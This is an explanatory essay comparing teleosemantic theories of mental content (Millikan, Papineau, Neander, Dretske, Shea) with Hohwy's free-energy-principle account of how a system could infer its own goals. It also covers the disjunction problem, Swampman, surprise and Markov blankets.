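# Teleosemantics and surprise minimisation: whether a system can infer its own goals

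## What makes an internal state right or wrong about the world

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories about what gives thoughts, perceptions and other internal states their meaning. On these theories, a state gets its meaning from the job that it, or the mechanism behind it, does for the organism, and in most versions a history of selection or learning fixes that job. The free energy principle comes from theoretical neuroscience, chiefly from the work of Karl Friston. It is a claim about all self-organising systems, which are systems that maintain their own form in a changing environment, as cells and animals do. Hohwy (2020), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, argued that the principle also yields an account of meaning, one that does without the known goals on which, in his view, teleosemantics relies.

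Both accounts address the old puzzle of how a physical state can be mistaken about the world, as some brain states apparently can. Having physical causes and effects isn't enough to explain this, because a landslide has those too and cannot be mistaken about anything.

### Content, misrepresentation and norms

Hohwy's example is a system that responds to animals. Whenever a dog comes into view, the system goes into a particular internal state, which an observer labels "dog". One day a sheep comes into view and the system goes into the same state. The obvious description is that the system has mistaken the sheep for a dog.

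That description relies on the notions of content, misrepresentation and norms. Content is what an internal state represents about the world, and it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. If the content of the "dog" state is that a dog is present, the state is true in front of a dog and false in front of a sheep. Misrepresentation occurs when a system applies a state to a situation that its content does not fit, as with the sheep. A norm is a standard that a process can meet or fail to meet, as opposed to a regularity in what the process does. If the system goes into its "dog" state nineteen times out of twenty when a dog appears, that is a regularity. The norm is that it should respond this way to dogs and only to dogs, which would still apply if the system often failed to do so.

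The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists several ways to assess mental states: beliefs are true or false, memories accurate or inaccurate, perceptions veridical or illusory, and desires satisfied or not. These assessments are not moral. Teleosemanticists generally hold that the norms behind them are descriptive, so a statement about what a state represents does not by itself entail that anyone ought to do anything.

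Philosophers focus on misrepresentation because it distinguishes thought from a simpler kind of meaning. In this simpler sense, the spots on a patient's skin mean measles only if she has measles. The sentence "she has measles" keeps its meaning even when it is false, and so does a thought. Many philosophers therefore treat the capacity to misrepresent as a condition for representing anything, and a theory that explained only accurate representation would leave out the feature that most needs explaining.

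### Why causes alone do not pick out the mistake

A natural first attempt is to explain what a state represents by what causes it. On this view, the "dog" state is about dogs because dogs cause it. In the crudest version of the theory, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if Fs, and nothing else, cause R.

When the sheep causes the state, the theory implies that the state never meant "dog", because dogs are not its only cause. The best remaining candidate is "dog or sheep", which makes the response to the sheep correct. The same applies to every other apparent error, such as a response to a fox in poor light or a large cat behind a hedge, because whatever causes the state is added to its content.

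Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor, "Semantics, Wisconsin Style". Knowing more about the mechanism does not solve the problem. An engineer with a complete wiring diagram could list every pattern of light that triggers the state, including those from all the dogs and some of the sheep. That list would fit a system that means "dog" and sometimes errs as well as it would fit one that means "dog or sheep" and does not err.

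One repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes sheep seen at dusk, but the state might now mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog". Fodor also asked why a state that means "dog" in good light should still mean "dog" in poor light, when the mistakes happen. And the theorist has to say which conditions are normal without defining them as those in which the system identifies dogs correctly, since correctness is what the theory is meant to explain. No repair of this kind has won general agreement.

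Theories based on probabilities do better, up to a point. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines eight theories that use only probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 hybrids of them. A made-up case shows how much the choice of probability matters. Suppose the system meets dogs and sheep equally often, a dog triggers the "dog" state 95 percent of the time, a sheep triggers it 2 percent of the time, and nothing else triggers it.

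- One theory assigns to the state whatever content is most probable given that the state has occurred. "A dog is present" scores 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98. "A dog or a sheep is present" scores 1. The disjunction wins, and it would win with any other numbers so long as sheep sometimes trigger the state.
- Another theory reverses the direction and assigns the content that makes the state most probable. "A dog is present" now scores 0.95, while the disjunction scores 0.485, the average of 0.95 and 0.02. Here "dog" beats "dog or sheep", and the response to the sheep comes out as a mistake.

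So some causal theories do leave room for error, but the reversed theory has a different weakness. A pattern of activity on the retina comes between the dog and the "dog" state in the causal chain, and it makes the state at least as probable as the dog does. A rule based on high probability therefore cannot select the dog over the retinal pattern, and the system ends up with no thoughts about animals. Roche and Sober call this the distality problem. Some of their theories could handle the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none could handle both. Their result covers only theories that use nothing beyond probabilities and causes, so a theory with some further ingredient might still succeed.

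Sober, Shapiro and Roche defend the causal approach in another way in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*. They argue that if a belief has a certain content whenever the two are positively correlated, misrepresentation is possible because correlations can have exceptions. That is right, but it does not settle which content the belief has. In a field of dogs, sheep, cows and goats, the "dog" state correlates with the presence of a dog, but also with the presence of a dog or a sheep. They go on to identify circumstances in which natural selection will lead organisms to form the narrower belief, but this appeals to something beyond the correlations.

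### Rules and teachers

The same difficulty appears in the philosophy of language as the rule-following paradox. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that any course of action can be made to accord with a rule, and in 1982 Saul Kripke based a sceptical argument on this remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she should have answered 5. Her past answers can't rule this out, because they fit both functions. Her dispositions can't either, because they determine only what she will answer, not what she should answer.

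Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, connected this argument to the disjunction problem. A speaker who applies "horse" to horses will also apply it to some horsey-looking cows on a dark enough night. If the word means whatever she is disposed to apply it to, it means "horse or cow", and she cannot misuse it. Boghossian treats causal theories as a kind of dispositional theory. He argues that, to succeed, a dispositional theory must identify which of a speaker's dispositions accord with the word's meaning, without using the notion of meaning.

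Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning something by a word places a speaker under any obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only hypothetical prescriptions in mind, which bind a person who already has a certain aim. The problem of the sheep arises however that dispute is settled, because it requires only a difference between correct and incorrect responses, which almost everyone accepts.

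Perhaps a teacher could supply the standard that makes an internal state right or wrong. In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that someone has labelled, such as pictures marked "dog" or "sheep". In self-supervised learning, the input is unlabelled and the system must get its corrections from the input itself, for instance by using one patch of a photograph to predict another. After sampling a dog's nose, it might predict an ear to the upper right.

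Labels make errors easy to count, but the teacher's standard defines what an error is. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about how to interpret the insides of neural networks, one of the two speakers describes an image classifier that mistakes a raccoon for a cat. The speaker observes that this is a misrepresentation only because people have a background standard on which the classifier should pick out real cats. We then need to explain the teacher's own grasp of "cat". To the system, a label is just another input, and how it should interpret the label is as open a question as how it should interpret the sheep.

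The alternative is to build the standard into the system's wiring instead of teaching it. Hohwy objects that this leads back to the causal account, because the wiring determines what the system would do in front of a sheep, but not whether it should do that.

### What a goal would add

A goal is an outcome that counts as success for a system. An internal state that has a purpose can fail to serve it, and a causal account alone does not explain what counts as failure.

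An organ's function can differ from what the organ actually does. The function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a gland that can no longer secrete any still has that function, which is why a doctor can call it damaged. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, so a silent heart that pumped well would have nothing wrong with it.

Suppose that dogs hunt the animal with the "dog" state, and that the state is for setting off flight when a dog is near. Fleeing from a sheep uses energy without helping the animal escape dogs. When a sheep sets off the state, the state has failed, even though every nerve fired as it was wired to. "Dog" is now a better reading than "dog or sheep", because sheep play no part in what the state is for. Boghossian leaves room for a solution like this when he suggests that the dispositions that matter might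 be those a person has when her cognitive mechanisms are functioning properly, provided a theorist can say what proper functioning is without circularity.

A reader who commented on the dialogue disagreed that error requires a purpose. The reader proposed that a "horse" response to a cow at night is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, as when the observer confidently expects to see a horse and a torch reveals a cow. People also confuse stars with comets, the reader added, and that error has no particular importance for evolutionary fitness. This seems right about how people detect mistakes, but it is less clear that it explains what makes them mistakes, because a prediction has content too. Before the torch can prove the observer wrong, something must make it the case that she expected "a horse" and not "a horse or a cow".

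A theory that explains content by goals cannot derive those goals from anyone's intentions without being circular, because intentions themselves have content. For example, a computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designer intended it to be, and the theory would still have to explain the content of that intention.

Hohwy's contrast with teleosemantics also raises the question of whether something must settle a system's goal before the system's model of its world enters the explanation, or whether the goal could come from that model. The model here is a set of expectations about what the system will sense and what causes those sensations.

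Teleosemantic theories usually explain what an internal state represents by its history. In *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Godfrey-Smith traces the approach to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. He describes the wider aim as explaining how a purely physical system could have inner states that are about things outside it, regardless of how any observer interprets them. In the standard version, the proper function of a state or mechanism is an effect that explains, through past selection, why it exists now. The "dog" state is about dogs because responding to dogs kept the mechanism in the population, or in the repertoire of an animal that learned it. The animal doesn't need to know or infer any of this for the function to exist.

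Hohwy starts from the idea that a system that persists keeps returning to a small range of its possible states. He takes that range to define the system's model of what it will sense. Surprise measures how improbable a sensation is under that model, and on his account, to exist as such a system is to keep surprise low. Teleosemantics, as he describes it, presupposes a known goal such as survival and treats minimising surprise as a means to it. He holds that a system can instead infer its own goals.

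## How teleosemantics derives content from function

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, makes the appeal to past selection more exact, with a definition of proper function that an item can satisfy in either of two ways. Stated roughly, an item has the proper function F if

- it is a copy of earlier items that performed F, partly thanks to the properties it shares with them, and it exists because they performed F; or
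- it comes from a device that has F as a proper function, and the device normally achieves F by producing items of this kind.

The second condition gives an item a "derived" proper function, which it can have even if nothing like it has existed before. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of a chameleon on a brown branch. Its skin may turn a shade that no chameleon has ever had, but the colour still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured the camouflage mechanism for matching skin to background. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses a common objection to Millikan's theory, that some contents of thought are new and so have no ancestors that selection could have favoured. Derived functions likewise allow a new thought to get its function from the older system that produced it.

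Millikan bases functions on history so that items can have functions they are unable to perform, as the damaged pineal gland does. Robert Cummins had defined a function as what a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system. By that definition, as Millikan points out, a part must be able to do something for that to be its function, so a heart too diseased to pump would not have the function of pumping. Clouds would also arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle, although they have no purpose.

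The selection that gives a trait its function is usually recent. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight, but an emu's wings no longer have that function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that recent selection determines a trait's function.

### Producers, consumers and the frog

Millikan's account of content applies to states that stand between two systems that selection or learning has fitted to work together. A producer makes the state and a consumer responds to it. The two can be separate animals, as when a beaver splashes the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was near and wasted energy when it was not, so the splash means there is danger at that place and time. A splash in another place means danger in that place.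 Millikan calls this kind of systematic correspondence a mapping rule.

Honeybee dances follow a more elaborate rule, in which the direction and length of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. In an example from Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. Foraging bees that responded to this dance by flying that far towards the sun did well in the past when nectar was there.

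As Papineau explains, the consumer interprets the state only in the sense of acting in a way that suits some condition. It does not have to understand the state, which avoids the regress that arises if one thought gets its meaning from a further thought about it.

To find the content, a theorist asks how the consumer performed its function on the occasions that led selection to preserve it. Millikan calls the answer a Normal explanation. Artiga notes in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the relevant explanation is the least detailed one. For the beavers, it includes the danger but not the constancy of gravity. "Normal" is capitalised as a technical term because the conditions in a Normal explanation can be rare. For example, sperm can perform their function only if an ovum is present, and for nearly all sperm that condition never holds.

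Philosophers usually test these theories with the example of a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Millikan's account of this case in four steps.

1. Identify the parts. The frog's visual system is the producer, and it makes a signal when something small, dark and moving comes into view. The consumer is the prey-catching system, the set of motor mechanisms that shoots out the tongue.
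2. Find the consumer's proper function. Earlier prey-catching systems spread through the population because they provided frogs with food, so providing food is the function.
3. Look at the past occasions on which these systems provided food, and ask what explains their success. The tongue went to a certain place, and food was there.
4. Read off the correspondence. A signal for a given place and time had to go with food at that place and time. Its content is therefore that there is frog food there.

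Suppose a speck of dirt blows past. The visual system makes its signal, the tongue shoots out, and the frog catches dirt. Nothing in the frog has broken down, but it has misrepresented the dirt, because past successes fixed the signal's content as "food is there" and there is no food. Dirt is among the causes of the signal, as sheep were among the causes of the "dog" state, but it does not become part of the content, because snapping at dirt never helped prey-catching systems persist.

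Errors can even outnumber successes. Vervet monkeys have a distinct alarm call for eagles, and monkeys that hear it look up. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of these calls. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that nineteen calls in twenty are false alarms, that a wasted glance reduces fitness by 1 unit, and that an eagle the troop fails to notice reduces it by 100. The false alarms lose 19 units in total and the one true alarm saves about 100, so selection will favour monkeys that call this readily. All of the benefit comes from the call that an eagle caused, so the call means "eagle". If the call meant whatever most often caused it, it would mean "cloud or aeroplane".

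The same method helps with the distality problem, which theories that use only probabilities and causes could not solve. Food nourishes a frog and a retinal image does not, so the food explains why snapping succeeded. Oxygen was also present on those occasions, but a theorist can exclude it by counting only conditions specific to the signal, since oxygen is just as plentiful when the signal is absent.

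Infected flies are a harder case. An infected fly could kill a frog, and so could a nearby crow. Karen Neander argued that Millikan's theory would therefore give the frog's signal an absurd content, such as "food that is not infected, with no crow standing by". Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of marking such conditions only if it were sensitive to signs of them, and the frog has no such signs to use. This reply is plausible, but it makes content depend on what the producer can detect as well as on what the consumer needs. A critic can then ask why the content includes food, since a frog cannot see nutritional value either.

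### Food, fly or small dark thing

Jerry Fodor argued that the frog's history leaves the content of its signal open. If flies were the only small, dark, moving things in its pond, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally good for frogs, and a theorist could describe the detector's function either way. The choice matters because snapping at a speck of dirt is a mistake if the detector's function is to detect flies, but not if it is to detect small, dark, moving things.

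A related difficulty arises even without this perfect overlap. Neander imagined a population of antelopes in which selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin. It increases oxygen uptake, which allows the antelopes to reach higher ground with richer summer pasture, so they are better fed and live longer. All of these effects helped the trait to spread, so any of them could be called its function. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to a small dark thing, which helped the frog to catch it, obtain nutrients, and so survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction come at the end of every such chain, so we cannot tell what a particular state represents by naming them as the goal.

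Papineau's solution is to give each part of an organism a specific function. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but if oxygen fails to circulate, the fault may lie in the lungs, so the heart's specific function is to pump. Papineau takes a component's specific function to be the most immediate effect it should produce, at the level of analysis where the component first appears as a single unanalysed part. The specific function of the prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, which it has done even if the insect is not swallowed. The signal that guides the system therefore means that a flying insect is in a certain direction.

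In 2003 Papineau thought the signal's content was indeterminate, because the signal might equally belong to a larger system for filling the stomach or for digesting prey. He now argues that it belongs to the prey-catching system. We can divide the stomach-filling system into a part that catches prey and a part that swallows it without mentioning the signal. The signal appears only when we divide the catching part further.

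For animals that have desires, Papineau locates the goal in the desire. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. The content of a belief is roughly the condition under which acting on the belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If a person goes to the fridge because of a desire for food and some belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Real actions depend on many beliefs at once, so Papineau applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and works out the content of each belief by comparing the sets it belongs to.

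The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some awkward cases for this account of desire. A man's desire to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree has no history of selection, and a desire for sunny weather cannot help bring about its own satisfaction. Papineau could reply that such desires recombine concepts that got their content in simpler desires and beliefs, but this reply still needs to be worked out in detail.

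Neander starts instead with what the sensory system responds to. On her theory, a sensory state represents C if two conditions hold. First, selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to C. Second, if selection also favoured responses to something closer to the system in the causal chain, such as the light reflected from C, it did so because responding to it was a means of responding to C, not the other way round. The second condition is her answer to the distality problem.

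The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never been causally sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to that. Neander therefore holds that the signal means "something small, dark and moving", and that a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at dirt. But a frog can still make mistakes. If its thalamus, deep in the brain, is damaged, it will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

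What counts as an error depends on which of the three contents we assign. The crumb of meat in this table is an added case on which Millikan's and Papineau's answers differ.

| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: "frog food" | Papineau: "flying insect" | Neander: "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A speck of dirt blowing past | Error | Error | Correct |
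| A dark crumb of meat that a keeper flicks past | Correct | Error | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | Error | Error | Error |

Neander defends her answer by appealing to mainstream scientific theories of vision, which hold that the visual system first represents the surface features of objects and only afterwards any deeper properties that matter for survival. Papineau thinks she is wrong to assume that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because the environment is unhelpful.

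In a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, a species called the kimu is colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, because their absence is what made climbing beneficial, whereas on Neander's theory it means "red". Pietroski adds that the kimu would eagerly approach a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag in it.

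Papineau replies that readers tend to imagine the kimu with a general-purpose visual system, which could help them find apples or notice blood. Then "red" might well be the right content, because it would explain success across all these activities. If the state only keeps the kimu away from snorf, he sees nothing odd in reading it as "snorf-free". Withrington sides with Neander and Pietroski, and argues that contents based on benefits do not match the contents that animal behaviour scientists ascribe on independent grounds.

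This dispute seems to be partly about what content is supposed to explain. "Red" explains why the kimu walk towards the flag, while "snorf-free" explains why climbing the hill kept them alive and walking towards the flag does not. The first explanation belongs in a theory of perception and the second in a theory of successful behaviour, and the history of selection contains the facts needed for both.

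### Goals that come from learning

Fred Dretske doubted that a simple innate detector like the frog's could provide a clear case of error. He began with the idea of indication. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and has a probability of 1 given the state and certain background conditions. False indication is therefore impossible. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something, a function it can fail to perform.

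He tested this idea against the example of ocean bacteria that oxygen kills. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment. But their function could just as plausibly be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly. Adding a second detector, such as a light sensor, would not help, because the function could then be to indicate "magnetic north or reduced light".

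Dretske concluded in 1986 that determinate content requires learning. Suppose the animal with the "dog" state first recognises dogs by sight, then learns to recognise them by their barking, and later by their smell. The list of signs keeps growing, but they all indicate dogs. On this view, conditioning has recruited the state to indicate dogs rather than any fixed list of sights, sounds and smells. A frog that cannot learn new ways to detect its prey would then have no determinate content of this kind.

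Requiring learning for all content is a serious drawback, since many perceptual abilities are innate. By 1988 Dretske had apparently dropped this requirement, although he still thought learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour. Philosophers also dispute whether learning solves the problem it was meant to solve. At any moment an animal has learned only a finite number of signs, so a critic can still say that the state indicates that one or another of those signs is present.

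Nicholas Shea also allows learning to create functions, but as one source among several. Producing an outcome is what he calls a task function if the outcome is robust and has been stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's persistence can stabilise it. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation, but Shea sets this case aside because a designer's intentions already have content. In a reply to criticism of his book, he suggests that in many central cases in cognitive science, task functions pick out which outputs count as successes.

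One of Shea's examples of learning is an experiment in which people had to touch a screen very quickly. They won 100 points for touching inside one circle and lost 100 for touching inside another that overlapped it. They learned from feedback to aim for the rewarding area. Touching that part of the screen became a task function, although none of their ancestors had benefited from it. A book review, *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, gives earthworms as an example of stabilisation by persistence, because their burrowing makes the soil more suitable for them.

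Selection, learning and persistence can give one animal conflicting goals. A rat may learn to press a lever that electrically stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Learning gives lever-pressing a task function, even though pressing the lever harms the rat's evolutionary prospects and does nothing to keep the rat alive. Shea accepts this result but regards such cases as marginal, and thinks content explains most when all three sources favour the same outcome, as they often do with food.

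Shea also insists that the stabilising must already have happened. Almost any output could help an organism to persist in the right circumstances, so defining functions by what would help, or is likely to help, would produce far too many of them. Future benefits also cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now. He calls his account a "very modern history" theory because a person's own recent past is enough to create a function.

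According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea's way of determining content resembles Millikan's and Papineau's. The frog's signal would therefore presumably be about food or prey, not a small dark shape. Shea also requires an internal state to have a usable relation to whatever it represents, such as a correlation.

### A duplicate with no history

If functions come from history, something without a history has no functions. Millikan drew this conclusion herself, asking the reader to imagine scattered molecules coming together by chance to form the reader's exact double. The thing that looks like the double's heart does not have the function of circulating blood, and when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either.

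Donald Davidson's 1987 version gave the problem its usual name, Swampman. A freak accident in a swamp produces an exact copy of Davidson. The copy talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing unusual. Yet on the standard teleosemantic theories, the copy has no beliefs or desires when he first appears, and none of his thoughts is true or false. Many people find this very hard to accept.

Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She offers her definition as a theory of what functions are, like chemistry's theory of what water is, and not as an account of how people use the word. In the real world, complex and useful organisation is a reliable sign that something has a function, but it isn't what gives the thing that function, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

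Papineau concedes more. He says people may be right that Swampman would have thoughts, but teleosemantics is a theory of what representation consists of in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. He admits that teleosemantics would be false if one turned up. Peter Schulte objects that even a merely possible Swampman with thoughts is a problem for the theory, because it is meant to reduce content to history, and this Swampman would have content without the history.

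Millikan's reply is consistent, but it leaves open why history should be part of what content is. A true belief that there are lobsters in a bay explains why someone who sets traps there catches them, and the same explanation would seem to work for Swampman. Papineau answers that every actual system that represents things has a history of selection, and that in practice nobody can work out how such a system operates without asking what its parts are for. He describes the second point as heuristic, and it supports the view that history is indispensable evidence about functions more clearly than the view that functions consist in history.

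Theories that count learning as a source of functions can partly answer the objection. On Shea's definition, functions can arise from an individual's recent past without any evolution. Swampman would begin to acquire them as he learned from feedback and as his actions helped to keep him alive, so the objection would apply mainly to his first moments. Some philosophers go further and define functions without any history of selection. On the historical theories, however, Davidson has goals and his physically identical copy Swampman does not, so a complete examination of a system's present state could not by itself establish what its goals are.

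### Whether functions depend on human norms

Cash makes a different objection in *The normativity problem*. Misrepresentation is possible only if a function is quite specific. The frog's snap at dirt is an error if its detector is for finding food, but not if it is for responding to small dark things. Cash argues that evolution does not supply functions this specific, and that teleosemanticists get them by tacitly relying on human normative practices, especially the practice of giving beliefs and desires as reasons for actions. In the frog's case, his objection would be that "it thought the dirt was food" strikes us as a sensible reason for snapping, and that we then treat it as something evolution had settled.

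Carolyn Price's defence of Millikan's theory closely fits this charge. She argued that the kimu's brain state means "snorf-free" because avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. She thinks the purpose of ascribing content is to make behaviour reasonable, which is the practice Cash has in mind.

Other teleosemanticists do not argue this way. Under Neander's rule, content depends on what the visual system was causally sensitive to and which of those sensitivities selection favoured, not on reasons. Shea treats both functions and the content of simple mental states as descriptive categories. He also claims that task functions belong to a cluster of properties that occur together in nature, which would give a theorist grounds for using them that are unrelated to how people justify their actions.

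These replies succeed once a theorist has adopted either Neander's rule or Papineau's, because facts about causes and selection then determine what the frog represents. But those facts do not determine which rule to adopt, and the arguments for the rival rules appeal to what someone wants to explain. This conclusion is weaker than Cash's, because explanatory interests guide the choice of categories throughout science. Karl Bergman argues that some indeterminacy about what frogs represent is harmless, since it resembles ordinary vagueness and need not extend to human beliefs.

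Cash's own proposal also has a drawback. He thinks that correctness exists only within human practices, and that evolution should explain how those practices arose. On that view, no representation was correct or incorrect before there were people, so no frog could have made a mistake then.

### What fixes the goal, and over what period

Hohwy objects that teleosemantics presupposes a known goal. An animal need not know its own functions, so the objection must be about what the theorist has to identify before assigning any content. Teleosemantic theories differ on what that is.

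| Theory | What fixes the goal | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The effect that explains why selection or learning preserved the consumer of the state | Many generations for an innate consumer, part of one lifetime for a learned one |
| Dretske (1986) | The conditioning that recruited the state to indicate something | The individual's lifetime |
| Papineau | The effect for which selection or reward favoured a desire or, in animals without desires, the specific function of the system that uses the state | Many generations for selection, the recent past for reward |
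| Neander | The response for which selection favoured the sensory system | Many generations |
| Shea | The robust outcome that selection, learning or the organism's persistence has stabilised | Anything from many generations to the individual's very recent past |

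## How the free energy principle gets from persistence to surprise minimisation

On each of these theories, a system's goals depend on something that has already happened to the system or its ancestors. The free energy principle starts from the fact that the system exists. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the principle, which is about what things must do given that they exist, with the many theories in biology about what things must do in order to exist.

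### Staying in probable states

The atoms in a mouse could also form a puddle or a cloud of dust, and very few of their possible arrangements would be a mouse. While it lives, the mouse keeps returning to roughly the same temperature, blood chemistry and shape, and after it dies its parts disperse. For Hohwy, a self-organising system exists in the sense that it keeps returning to a small set of states.

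He illustrates the idea with a system that tends to visit only states 17 to 21 out of a vast number. At a random moment, the system would probably be in one of those five states and would be very unlikely to be in state 87. Those five states define its model, but the argument so far doesn't require the system to store this model anywhere.

The next step is from states to sensations. The world affects a system through its boundary, such as a cell's membrane or an animal's skin and sense organs. In this literature, any such effect counts as a sensation, whether or not the system feels anything. An animal that falls into a volcano or starts to drown has sensations that are highly improbable for its kind, and they will destroy its boundary if they continue. A system that persists must therefore have mostly probable sensations. Since its surroundings keep changing, it usually has to act to keep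 its sensations probable.

The surprise of a sensation s, given a model m, is

−ln p(s|m)

where p(s|m) is the probability of s under the model and ln is the natural logarithm. A sensation that was certain to occur has a surprise of 0, and the number rises as the probability falls. The unit is the nat. Many authors write "surprisal" to avoid confusion with the feeling. Surprise is always relative to a model: being out of water is surprising for a fish but not for a cat.

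Suppose a system can have 1,000 different sensations. It spends 99 percent of its time divided equally among five of them, and the remaining 1 percent divided equally among the other 995. Each of the five has a probability of 0.198 and a surprise of 1.62 nats, while each of the others has a surprise of 11.5 nats. The system's average surprise over time is about 1.7 nats. If the system fell apart and all 1,000 sensations became equally probable, the average would rise to 6.9 nats. This average is the entropy of the distribution. A system that keeps its form keeps this average low, though it can still have an occasional large surprise.

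*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) rejects the idea that living things escape the second law of thermodynamics by staying organised. Under this law, entropy increases in an isolated system, but an organism is not isolated. It takes in energy and increases the entropy of its surroundings.

Statisticians call p(s|m) the evidence for the model m, or its marginal likelihood, because it measures how strongly the model predicted what was observed. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this evidence, so a system that avoids surprising sensations is also collecting evidence for its model. If one model gave an observation a probability of 0.26 and a rival gave it 0.52, the observation would favour the rival by a factor of two, and its surprise would be lower under the rival by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

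### A steady state and a boundary

Early versions of this argument were informal. From about 2012, Friston and his colleagues restated it in the mathematics that physicists use for systems with random disturbances. This required them to define exactly what it means for a system to keep returning to the same states and to be distinct from its surroundings.

The exact version of the first idea is a nonequilibrium steady state. A system is at a steady state when the probability of finding it in each of its states stays the same over time. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) explains "nonequilibrium" with a cup of coffee. Cream spreads until the mixture is even, and the cup is then at equilibrium because any movement of the cream is as likely as the reverse movement. If someone keeps stirring in one direction, the mixture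 stays even, but the liquid circulates and the stirring uses energy. The cup is then at a nonequilibrium steady state. Like the stirred cup, organisms need a constant supply of energy to stay the same.

At a steady state, the average motion of a system has two parts. One part circulates among equally probable states. The other moves the system towards more probable states, which means towards lower surprise. Random disturbances keep knocking the system away from its usual states, and *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) explains that the system's dynamics tend to push it back.

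Suppose an animal's temperature follows a bell curve around 37 degrees, with a standard deviation of half a degree. A temperature of 38 degrees then has 2 nats more surprise than 37, and an animal at 38 degrees will on average cool down. The surprise of a temperature is calculated from how often the animal has it, so "it tends to return to 37 degrees" and "it tends to reduce its surprise" describe the same fact. Friston and his co-authors accept this, and call the principle "so simple that it is (almost) tautological".

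The second idea is formalised as a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Given the state of the blanket, knowing what is happening outside gives no further information about the inside, and vice versa. For a bacterium, the states divide into four groups.

- External states belong to the surroundings, such as the sugar in the water.
- Sensory states are the part of the blanket that the surroundings act on, such as receptors on the membrane.
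- Internal states include the chemistry inside the cell.
- Active states are the part of the blanket through which the cell acts on its surroundings, such as the flagella that it swims with.

The blanket is a boundary between variables. Ramstead and colleagues stress that it need not coincide with a physical surface, although in a cell it roughly does. Millidge and colleagues add that the definition is symmetrical, so if the bacterium's internal states model the water, then by the same mathematics the water models the bacterium. A blanket alone therefore does not explain why we should attribute a model of the world to the organism and not to its environment.

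### Which systems meet these conditions

Friston once argued that systems whose parts interact only over short distances should generally have Markov blankets, but later work made this less certain. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots* (2026), a study of spots that multiply in a simulation of two chemicals, cites a 2022 result that blankets are not the general rule in weakly coupled linear systems. Blankets in those systems require most of the parts to have no direct influence on each other. The study also illustrates how much the theory assumes, since the steady state for the simulated chemicals is a probability distribution over about two million variables.

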